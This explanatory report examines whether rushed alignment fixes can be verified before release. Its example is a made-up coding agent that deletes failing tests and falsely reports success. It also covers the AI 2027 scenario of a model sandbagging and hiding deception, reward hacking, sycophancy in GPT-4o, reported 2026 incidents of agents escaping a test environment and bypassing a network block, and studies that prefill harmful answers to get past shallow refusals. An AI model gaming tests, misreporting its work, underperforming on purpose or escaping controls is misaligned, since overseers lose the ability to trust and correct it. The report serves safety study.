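# Hurried alignment fixes, and whether they can be verified before an AI model is deployed

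## What is an alignment fix, and what makes one superficial?

An alignment fix, or patch, is a change to an AI model, or to the system around it, meant to stop an observed unwanted behaviour, such as lying to users, cheating on tasks or taking actions without permission. A developer that discovers such behaviour shortly before release can retrain the model, add a filter, hold the model back or release it anyway. A hurried fix may stop the behaviour in general or only on the tests that exposed it, and the two results can look exactly the same on the day of release.

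### From training to release

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text, using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the developer runs the network on an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights after each prediction to make the next one slightly better. The network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning this way, but it does not learn a consistent way of answering. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since both occur in the text it learned from.

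Post-training determines how a model answers. *Fixing It in Post* (2025), a comparative study of post-training data, gives the typical order of the stages. The model first goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers to a large collection of instructions. Preference fine-tuning then shifts it towards the kind of answer that people prefer. In reinforcement learning, which often follows, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The grader can be a person, another model or, for programming, a set of tests that the code has to pass. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, sorts most current methods into the two families named in its title.

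heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international scientific assessment, reports that capability improvements increasingly come from post-training. A late safety fix therefore often changes the same weights, during the same weeks, as the work that makes the model more capable.

During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model as it was at that point. Staff test a promising checkpoint by measuring its abilities, looking for dangerous ones, and deliberately trying to make it misbehave (red teaming). Employees may start using it for their own work while the tests are still running. Finally, the developer releases the model to the public, sometimes after releasing it to a few customers. The release usually comes with a system card, the developer's report on what the model can do and how it performed in the tests.

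If testing finds a fault in a model, developers can't fix it by correcting a line of code, because the fault isn't in any particular line. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario about an AI race, quotes OpenAI comparing model training to training a dog rather than to ordinary programming. It adds that a company can write down how its model should behave and train it to behave that way, but can't directly check whether the training worked.

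### Five kinds of fix

Suppose a company has built a coding agent, a model that reads, edits and runs code with little supervision. A programmer asks it to repair a payment module so that the module passes its forty tests. The agent gets thirty-seven to pass, deletes the other three, and reports that all tests pass. It learned to do this during reinforcement learning, which rewarded it whenever a test run ended without a failure, even if it had deleted the failing tests. The company plans to release the agent in two weeks.

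The agent is made up, but real models have shown similar faults. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention a training run at OpenAI in which models hacked the grading system for higher scores. OpenAI's researchers caught them partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

The company can choose from five kinds of fix, which the table lists in order of how deeply they change the model. The times are rough estimates based on the work involved, and they don't include retesting.

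| Fix | What changes | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | The standing text that the model receives before each task | Minutes to hours |
| Outside filter | A separate program or model that checks inputs, outputs or actions | Hours for a simple rule, weeks for a trained classifier |
| Further training | The weights, through new examples or rewards | Days to weeks |
| Repair of the training data or reward | The source of the fault, and then the weights, through a rerun of the affected training | Weeks to months |
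| Return to an earlier checkpoint | The whole model, in exchange for an older copy | Hours to load, weeks or months to regain the lost skills |

In the first fix, the company adds a sentence to the instructions forbidding the agent to delete tests, and the deletions stop in the next trial. The success would be superficial if the agent now marked the three tests as "skip", which leaves them in the file but keeps them from running. The model's weights are also unchanged, so a customer who writes different instructions may get the old behaviour back in full.

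A filter could reject every edit that removes a test, but the agent might then keep each test and rewrite it so that it checks nothing. A stronger version locks the test folder to block all edits to the tests. The agent can still write code that recognises the inputs in the forty tests and returns the expected answers without computing them.

Filters can still be a good choice. A bank that uses the agent wants its tests intact, and a locked folder protects them whether or not the agent would otherwise have tampered with them. The *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (2025) describes how developers increasingly combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that the failure of one does less damage. The company's mistake would be to treat a month of intact tests as proof that the agent has stopped trying to cheat.

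Further training does change the agent. The company might collect several hundred cases in which a test cannot be made to pass, write out the right response (leave the test alone and report that it fails), and train the agent to imitate it. Or it might resume reinforcement learning with a penalty for deleting tests. The first method can teach something much narrower than the company meant. If all the examples are in Python, the agent may leave Python tests alone but still delete control totals that don't add up when somebody asks it to tidy a spreadsheet. The penalty applies only to deletions that the grader detects, so an agent that deletes a test and hides the deletion loses no points.

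To repair the reward, the company would score the agent against a hidden copy of the tests, add some tests that the agent has never seen, and rerun the reinforcement learning from a checkpoint that predates the fault. This would address the cause of the behaviour, but it would take more than two weeks. A company in a hurry might instead train the current agent on the corrected reward for a few days. Deletion would no longer be rewarded, but a habit built up over months of training might persist in situations that the brief retraining didn't cover.

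Last, the company could go back to a checkpoint from before the coding practice. That version may delete nothing, possibly because it can't program well enough to reach the last three tests. If the company then resumes training with the old reward, it should expect the trick to return as the model gets better at programming.

Quick fixes therefore mostly leave the weights alone or change them only slightly, which is the main reason hurry and superficiality go together, but they are separate properties. Locking the folder takes an afternoon and does its limited job well, while a company can spend three months on a new reward that has a loophole.

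The example also contains two faults, the deletion and the false report, and a fix can remove one but leave the other. If an agent deletes three tests and openly admits doing so, it is still a bad programmer, but the person in charge can restore the tests.

### Three questions about a fix

A superficial fix removes the behaviour where the developer tested for it, but leaves it in other situations or lets it come back easily. A robust fix holds more widely, in three separate senses.

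**Does the fix hold in new situations?** A fix passes this test if the agent behaves properly on work that looks nothing like the training examples, such as code in another programming language, a spreadsheet, or a laboratory protocol with a failed control.

**Does the fix hold under pressure?** The pressure may come from someone trying to break the fix, or from the task itself. For example, a tester might tell the agent that the build must be free of errors in ten minutes, and give it a bug it cannot solve in that time.

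**Does the fix survive later training?** Developers keep changing a model after a fix, and customers may fine-tune it, nearly always for reasons unrelated to the fix. Training the model to run faster, for example, could accidentally undo the fix.

A fix can pass on one of these and fail on another. Suppose the agent leaves tests alone in every language the company tries, but deletes them again when the ten-minute deadline appears. That fix generalises but fails under pressure. Another fix might withstand a week of determined red teaming, but a routine update with the old reward could then bring the deletions back. The narrow Python lesson might last through a dozen updates without changing what the agent does with the spreadsheet. A claim that a fix held up in testing is therefore incomplete unless it states which of the three was tested.

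The third question applies differently to filters. Retraining the agent does not touch the locked folder, so in one sense the filter survives automatically. But the retrained agent may be better at writing code that fools the tests, in which case the lock protects less than it did. Retests after an update should therefore cover the filter and model together.

The answers to all three questions are matters of degree. A fix that cuts test deletions on unfamiliar work from one task in twenty to one in two thousand is a large improvement. Whether it is enough depends on how many tasks the agent will do and how much harm a deleted test does.

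### Patch resistance

The worry that patches merely move a problem is older than coding agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described it early on in *Patch resistance* and *Nearest unblocked strategy*, two entries on the online encyclopedia Arbital. He calls a difficulty patch-resistant if most simple solutions will fail to remove it and will regenerate it somewhere else. A patch-resistant difficulty may still have a solution.

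Yudkowsky describes a system that maximises an explicit score, its utility function. In his main example, the score is human happiness. The system starts out telling jokes and taking out the garbage, but as it grows more capable, it begins to plan to give people heroin. The programmers subtract points for heroin, and it turns to cocaine. They penalise every known drug, and it sets out to invent a new one. In symbols, the system maximises $U_i$, and its best option is $X_i$, which people dislike. The programmers add a penalty $P_i$ that covers $X_i$, which gives a new score $U_{i+1}$, and for a while the behaviour looks fine. Then the system becomes more capable and gains more options. Its new optimum $X_{i+1}$ is very similar to $X_i$ but differs just enough to fall outside the penalty.

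He gives three conditions under which to expect this. The system must be searching for whatever achieves a goal, so that it keeps looking for other routes when one is blocked. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the similar routes, unlike tic-tac-toe, where one can list every square. And the designers must be unable to state exactly what they value. Reinforcement learning on code comes fairly close to meeting all three. The agent learns whatever makes the test run succeed, deleting, skipping, emptying and gaming a test are similar routes to that result, and nobody can state exactly what counts as an honest repair.

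In a comment on the entry on unblocked strategies, someone named Paul objects that sensible people are unlikely to build a system that maximises something subject to a growing list of exceptions. Such a design looks doomed to him for many reasons, and he expects researchers to work on better ones. According to the reply, the disagreement is about whether advanced systems will turn out to be maximisers of some kind, whatever their designers intended.

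Later practice weakens the part of Yudkowsky's case that rests on the difficulty of conveying what people value. Developers do not write utility functions for language models, which learn from a vast amount of human writing in which the idea of cheating appears many times. A few hundred good examples might call up that whole idea rather than one instance of it. Even the pessimistic *AI 2027* assumes that a pre-trained model understands human concepts fairly well, and that where its version of a concept differs from a person's, as it may with "virtuous", people probably disagree about the concept too. The part of Yudkowsky's case about search remains stronger, because a reward for passing tests still rewards every unblocked way of passing them.

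Arbital also describes a more hopeful case. Early AI researchers tried to represent in logic that a burglar alarm suggests a burglar unless there has been an earthquake, and they had to keep adding special rules. Causal models later handled the same inferences compactly. On this view, a long run of patches is a sign that the developer has the wrong structure. One of Yudkowsky's remedies is to list what a system may do instead of what it may not, and the locked test folder is a small example of that.

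He warns that whatever a developer had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher one. He thinks this is far more dangerous when developers are under immense pressure to "just get the thing running today."

### The same worry as a story

*AI 2027* is a fictional scenario in which a company called OpenBrain faces that pressure. Its authors meant it as a serious forecast and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. They have since said that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Because the events are invented, the story is not evidence of how often real fixes fail, but it does show in detail how one could fail without anybody noticing.

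In the spring of the story, OpenBrain trains a model called Agent-3 to be honest, and the observed rate of lies and fabricated results falls. Its researchers cannot tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying. By September they have a successor, Agent-4, which began as a copy of Agent-3, and they have noticed several odd things about it. It does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been trying to do them badly. Probes, detectors that read a model's internal activity, keep flagging thoughts of deception and takeover. But probes raise false alarms, and each finding has a possible innocent explanation. The safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and bring back Agent-3.

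The safety team asks to return to an earlier checkpoint, and the argument against this is that a Chinese competitor is two months behind. From here the story has two endings. In one, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain edits the document that sets out the model's rules and does a little retraining with a new technique. The warning signs go away, but the fault remains, and Agent-4 is more careful from then on. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) recounts the other ending, in which the company establishes that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down.

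## Does competition shorten safety work?

In *AI 2027*, fear of a close competitor keeps Agent-4 in use. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman expressed similar reasoning mathematically twelve years earlier in *Racing to the precipice* (2013), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, teams skimp on safety to finish first, and each team's skimping gives the others a reason to do the same.

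The claim that competition makes developers spend less time on safety needs separate evidence from the claim that this makes their fixes worse. A company can cut its tests from months to days without harming its fixes if the extra time would have revealed no further problems, and a company with no rivals can still release a bad fix.

### A model of a race

In the racing model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, $c - s$, wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$, where $s$ is the winner's own safety level.

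A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at $1 - e$, and a disaster at 0, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ the team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's perfectly safe AI as bad as a disaster. If $\mu$ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by dropping precautions. If $\mu$ is small, a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by dropping a few.

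Suppose two teams have $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, and neither knows how capable either of them is. (Armstrong and his co-authors thought this close to the real situation in 2013, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build.) Both start at complete safety, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowered its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by one percentage point. Since a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, this would add about 0.01 to its expected payoff. The extra risk matters only if the team wins, which happens about half the time, so it would subtract about 0.005. The team would therefore gain about 0.005 overall by lowering its safety, and the other team makes the same calculation.

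As both teams cut safety, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. At $s = 0.5$, the gain from a further cut has fallen to 0.005, the same as the loss, so both teams stop cutting. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is now 50 per cent, and each team's expected value from the race is 0.25, half of what it would be if both had stayed at complete safety.

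The result also depends on what the teams know. Suppose their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6. If they know nothing, both choose a safety level of 0.5 as before, and the stronger team wins with a score of 0.3 against 0.1. If each knows only its own capability, they choose 0.4 and 0.3, and the stronger team still wins, but with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which equals its lead in capability. The rival could then catch up only by giving up all safety, which would make disaster certain, so it has nothing to gain by trying. The leader wins with an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

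The table gives the general formulas for the winner's safety level, which cannot exceed 1, and the chance of disaster averaged over all possible capabilities when $\mu = 1$. Here $x$ is the winner's capability and $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety | Two teams, $e = 1$ | Two teams, $e = 0.5$ | Five teams, $e = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | $\mu/(en)$ | 50% | 0% | 80% |
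| Only their own | $x/(en - e + 1)$ | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everybody's | $\Delta/e$ | 67% | 42% | 83% |

Less enmity lowers the risk in every case. More teams usually raise it, except when each team knows only its own capability and $\mu$ is high. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. An unexpected result is that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When enmity is low, however, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own. Suggested remedies include merging teams, building trust and agreeing on common aims.

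AI companies now know, or believe they know, a good deal about each other. According to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, in 2026 OpenAI set an internal model to work on a famous unsolved mathematics problem after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already solved such a problem.

The racing model simplifies in ways that matter for alignment fixes. It has one race with one prize, whereas developers release models every few months and can withdraw one that misbehaves. It assumes that each team knows its own safety level, but a company with a superficial fix may believe its level is 0.9 when it is 0.5. Its score also subtracts safety from capability, so precautions can never help a team win.

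### Shorter tests

The best-known report of shortened testing appeared in the Financial Times in April 2025. According to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before release but gave testers only days to evaluate its new model o3. People involved said the testing had become less thorough and had too few resources, and sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, whose title quotes a tester, draws on the same report and adds that testers sometimes had less than a week.

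Two complaints were about the quality of the tests. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune versions of its models to see how much they could help with misuse such as building biological weapons, but according to the report it did this only with older, less capable models. It also tested checkpoints that it later changed before release, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, OpenAI similarly said that it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed automated tests that could keep up.

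This is good evidence of competitive pressure, because people close to the work named the competitors, but it is weaker evidence of harm. Automation can do in hours what once took a team weeks, though only for questions that someone has already turned into a test. Neither summary mentions a fault in o3 that a longer examination would have caught.

Sources for 2026 give dates and procedures, but no length of time comparable to GPT-4's six months. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, its next flagship model, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. After more evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet this threshold.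 The 25 days between the two statements cover one question about one model, so they don't provide that comparison. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass a safety review before it moved from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company wrote that its new requirements slowed releases, but did not say by how much.

### Promises that depend on rivals

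OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, announced in April 2025, allows the company to lower its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements in the same area would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

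The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents less harm once the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. Its last condition, that OpenAI remain more protective than the rival, is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, but it makes OpenAI's minimum depend on the rival's safeguards. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still meet the condition.

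The argument also works much better for misuse than for misalignment. A terrorist who can get instructions from one model gains little from a second. But a rival's release of an agent that deletes customers' files doesn't justify releasing another, because the second would delete different files. The clause doesn't distinguish between misuse and misalignment, though it applies only to the areas that the framework tracks, which are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Ordinary lying or flattery therefore falls outside it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

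In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its safety policy's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the racing model with public capabilities, where the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. The best argument for the change also comes from the model. In it, only the winner's precautions count, so a careful team that stops alone may let a careless one win.

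Both policies show that the companies expect pressure from rivals and have given themselves flexibility to respond to it. To show that this pressure damaged a fix, someone would have to find a case in which one of the companies used that flexibility and released something worse.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI explained what went wrong in unusual detail, first in the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then, on 2 May, in the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update was meant to improve the model's personality rather than fix its alignment, but it went through the checks an alignment fix would go through, and OpenAI then had to remove the fault quickly.

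The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward to the reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

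Before the release, OpenAI ran its automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. But one measure OpenAI looks at in such tests is the thumbs-up, which it had just added to the training, so a model that had learned to please people would do well.

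Employees experienced in shaping the model's behaviour also spent time talking to it. They did not name sycophancy as a problem, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not made that research part of the process.

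OpenAI had good metrics, but a few people were uneasy. It relied on the metrics and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. The model was validating people's doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night the company changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. OpenAI says this removed much of the harm, but gives no measurement. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

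OpenAI then changed its release process. It had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and a bad result would not directly have stopped a launch. It promised to treat these faults, and personality problems, as reasons to block a release, even on qualitative evidence alone. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an extra trial phase for some releases in which volunteers would use the model and report back.

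Neither account mentions a competitor or a deadline. Another month of the same tests would probably have produced the same good results, since none of them measured flattery, and flattery may well have improved the results of the user trial. Extra time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to find out what was bothering its testers and write a test for it, which is roughly what it did after the rollback. OpenAI says it trusted the wrong measurements, though commercial pressure may have made it less willing to wait.

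### Competition as a reason to align

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition has improved safety work, because companies that want to release models quickly have a strong incentive to build tools that find and correct misbehaviour quickly. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor. One model holds long, realistic conversations with another to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery and similar faults, and a third model scores the result. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said the benefit is having an alignment metric "to hill-climb on", meaning that developers can try one change after another and keep whatever improves the score.

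Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 while the models became more capable. Rinehart says that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made significant progress, but he calls xAI "a different story altogether". That exception is a problem for his argument because xAI faces the same competition, so something else must explain why the others improved. The trend also partly reflects developers' work to improve the scores.

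Still, the argument exposes a real weakness in the racing model, which assumes that safety work can only slow a team down. A coding agent that deletes failing tests is a worse product than one that doesn't, and a company that fixes it will sell more. The model should count safety work as an advantage in such cases. Whether competition helps therefore depends a good deal on whether customers can see the fault, since one that appears only when nobody is watching loses no sales. GPT-4o showed both possibilities within one week. Users in the trial seemed to like the flattering version, but early use after the full release led OpenAI to withdraw it.

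Rinehart borrows a broader argument from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that societies learn what is safe largely by trying things and correcting their mistakes. On this view, stopping because the next step might be dangerous would also mean giving up the knowledge needed to manage the danger. The argument fits faults like GPT-4o's, which OpenAI could reverse in days, but it fits irreversible faults badly. Rinehart accepts that nothing guarantees alignment will keep up with much more capable models.

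### Models held back, and worried staff

Several decisions in 2026 suggest that competing companies sometimes wait. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported that in April, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected technology and security companies because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. However, Anthropic was responding to possible misuse, not to a misalignment it had failed to fix.

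OpenAI's delays had more to do with the behaviour of its models. In July hundreds of its agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security reports that the stricter security caused significant costs and delays, and that new monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed for the activity it covered. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, says that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around a network block on 20 September. OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

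InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Keeping another Anthropic model, "Model 2", inside the company probably shouldn't count as a sacrifice, because Anthropic told Axios that the model was one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026).

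These delays show that companies can tolerate waiting, at least for some weeks. OpenAI's delays followed embarrassing incidents or warning signs in tests, which meant it also had more to lose by carrying on. Its rivals did not necessarily stop at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic had just said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards.

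OpenAI later said that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The company used this claim to argue for shared limits on AI development, so that cautious developers would not fall behind. In the racing model, such an agreement could leave both teams better off, but each has a reason to break it, because a team gains from its first cut below complete safety. OpenAI's proposal does not specify who would check compliance. Governments may not want to slow down either. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the country could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

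Some employees doubt that their companies will keep waiting to release their strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. These sources said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Researchers with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Some insiders thought the control problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

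An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed pre-training to allow more security work.

Mills's sources are unnamed, and they mostly fear a decision that executives have not yet made. The number of similar accounts is still reasonable evidence of pressure inside both companies, but Mills does not describe a particular fix that either company rushed and got wrong. The technical worries in her report have less to do with time pressure. Sources told her that reinforcement learning makes capable models better at gaming their rewards, and that some of the most advanced models write a misleading "cover story" in their chain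 of thought. A developer who trains such a model against the faults it can see might remove only those faults, however long it spends.

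## Why does training against a known failure often change only the surface?

Training examples show a model what to do in particular situations, and many policies (ways of choosing what to do) fit the same examples. If the company with the coding agent uses only Python examples, an agent that has learned to be honest about its failures and one that has only learned to leave Python tests alone will get the same scores.

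The formula for the training loss shows why. Suppose there are $N$ examples, each with a situation $x_i$ and a correct response $y_i$, and the policy $\pi$ gives that response a probability of $\pi(y_i \mid x_i)$. Training reduces the loss

$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$$

This formula includes only the $N$ training situations, so two policies that agree on all of them have the same loss, even if one of them deletes control totals from every spreadsheet it opens. Which policy training produces depends largely on the weights it starts from. Training changes the weights in small steps that shrink as the loss approaches zero, so it tends to settle on a policy that was easy to reach from the old one.

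The easiest policy for training to reach is sometimes a broad one. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in its training. This broad effect of narrow training is known as emergent misalignment.

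The model's earlier training also matters. Researchers at Anthropic taught two groups of models different accounts of the values behind certain preferences about cheese. They then fine-tuned both groups on identical examples of those preferences, which fitted either account. When asked about literature, transport, art and politics, each group showed the values from its own account.

Researchers have studied three ways a fix can be narrow. It may affect only the first words of an answer, hold only in some contexts, or fade when training continues.

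### The first few words of an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to find where in an answer safety training has its effect. For two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, they compared the released chat version, which refuses harmful requests, with the base version from before that training.

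The comparison used 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer that came from a model with broken safeguards. Qi and colleagues showed both versions the request and the beginning of the harmful answer, and recorded how each version predicted the next token. They repeated this at every position in the answer. To measure how much the predictions differed, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

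$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Here $P(v)$ is the probability the chat version gives token $v$, and $Q(v)$ is the probability the base version gives it. The divergence is zero if the two predictions agree and grows as they differ more.

As an invented example, suppose the model can only refuse or comply. At the first position, the base version refuses with probability 0.10 and the chat version with probability 0.98. The divergence is then $0.98 \ln(0.98/0.10) + 0.02 \ln(0.02/0.90)$, or about 2.16. Thirty tokens into a harmful answer, the base version breaks off with probability 0.10 and the chat version with probability 0.15. The divergence there is only about 0.01, so the safety training has changed almost nothing at that point.

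The real models showed this pattern, with high divergence for the first few tokens and much lower divergence afterwards. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. To test how much the first few words alone affect the rest of an answer, they supplied the opening words of each answer to the base versions, which had received no safety training. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

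| Opening words supplied | Llama-2-7B, base version | Gemma-7B, base version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A base model has learned from its training text that a response that opens as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore succeed on most tests just by making the model very likely to open with a refusal. The chat versions of Llama and Gemma do rely on stock openings. On the same requests, Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7 per cent of the time.

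The protection was much weaker once an answer had started harmfully. The chat version of Llama almost never gave a harmful answer when it wrote the answer from the beginning. When it was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1 per cent of cases, and with forty tokens it did so in 57.0 per cent.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example answers refuse at once, since nobody would naturally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning the grader sees only what the model itself writes. A model that always opens with a refusal never produces a bad beginning, so it never loses points for what it would do after one. In symbols, the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is

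$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is its first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing only the first factor.

Training on a complete refusal still changes mainly the beginning of the model's response. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to continue in the direction its text has already taken. The paper defines a base model as autoregressively consistent on a set of texts if for every text and every $\epsilon > 0$ there is a position $t_c$ after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$.

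Training on a token changes the model little if the model already predicts that token well. The model computes a raw score for each token, then turns the scores into probabilities. Training raises the correct token's score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.10, this factor is 0.90. If the model gives a later word a probability of 0.95, because the refusal is already under way, the factor is only 0.05. Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this for two common training methods.

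They also measured the probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful requests that each had a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of answer, the probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues point out that this is high for ordinary language, where many wordings would do, but it is far below the near certainty in their proof. At 0.5 the push is weaker than at the start but still substantial, so the explanation accounts for weak learning later in the answer but not for a complete lack of it.

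Bach, Nguyen and colleagues give a second reason in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*. An early token influences the prediction of every token after it, so the weights that affect it receive corrections from many positions, while a late token contributes only its own correction. In their measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, divergence again fell, from about 1.8 near the start to about 0.5 later on. The tokens that the base version still preferred more strongly than the chat version did were mostly punctuation and formatting, so much of what the safety training left unchanged was probably harmless.

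This kind of shallowness was fairly easy to reduce. Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama further to recover from a bad start. They made 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases the refusal came at once, and in the other half after up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To keep the model useful, they mixed in ordinary requests paired with its own earlier answers. Afterwards, when an answer was started with five harmful tokens, the model continued harmfully in 2.8 per cent of cases, down from 42.1. With forty tokens, the rate fell from 57.0 to 4.5 per cent. The model's general abilities barely changed.

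The gain was smaller against inputs that a program had optimised to break refusals. On the same requests, the success rate of these inputs fell from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent. Lyu and colleagues argue that recovery training should cover the whole answer, because a model that begins well can still go wrong partway through and continue that way.

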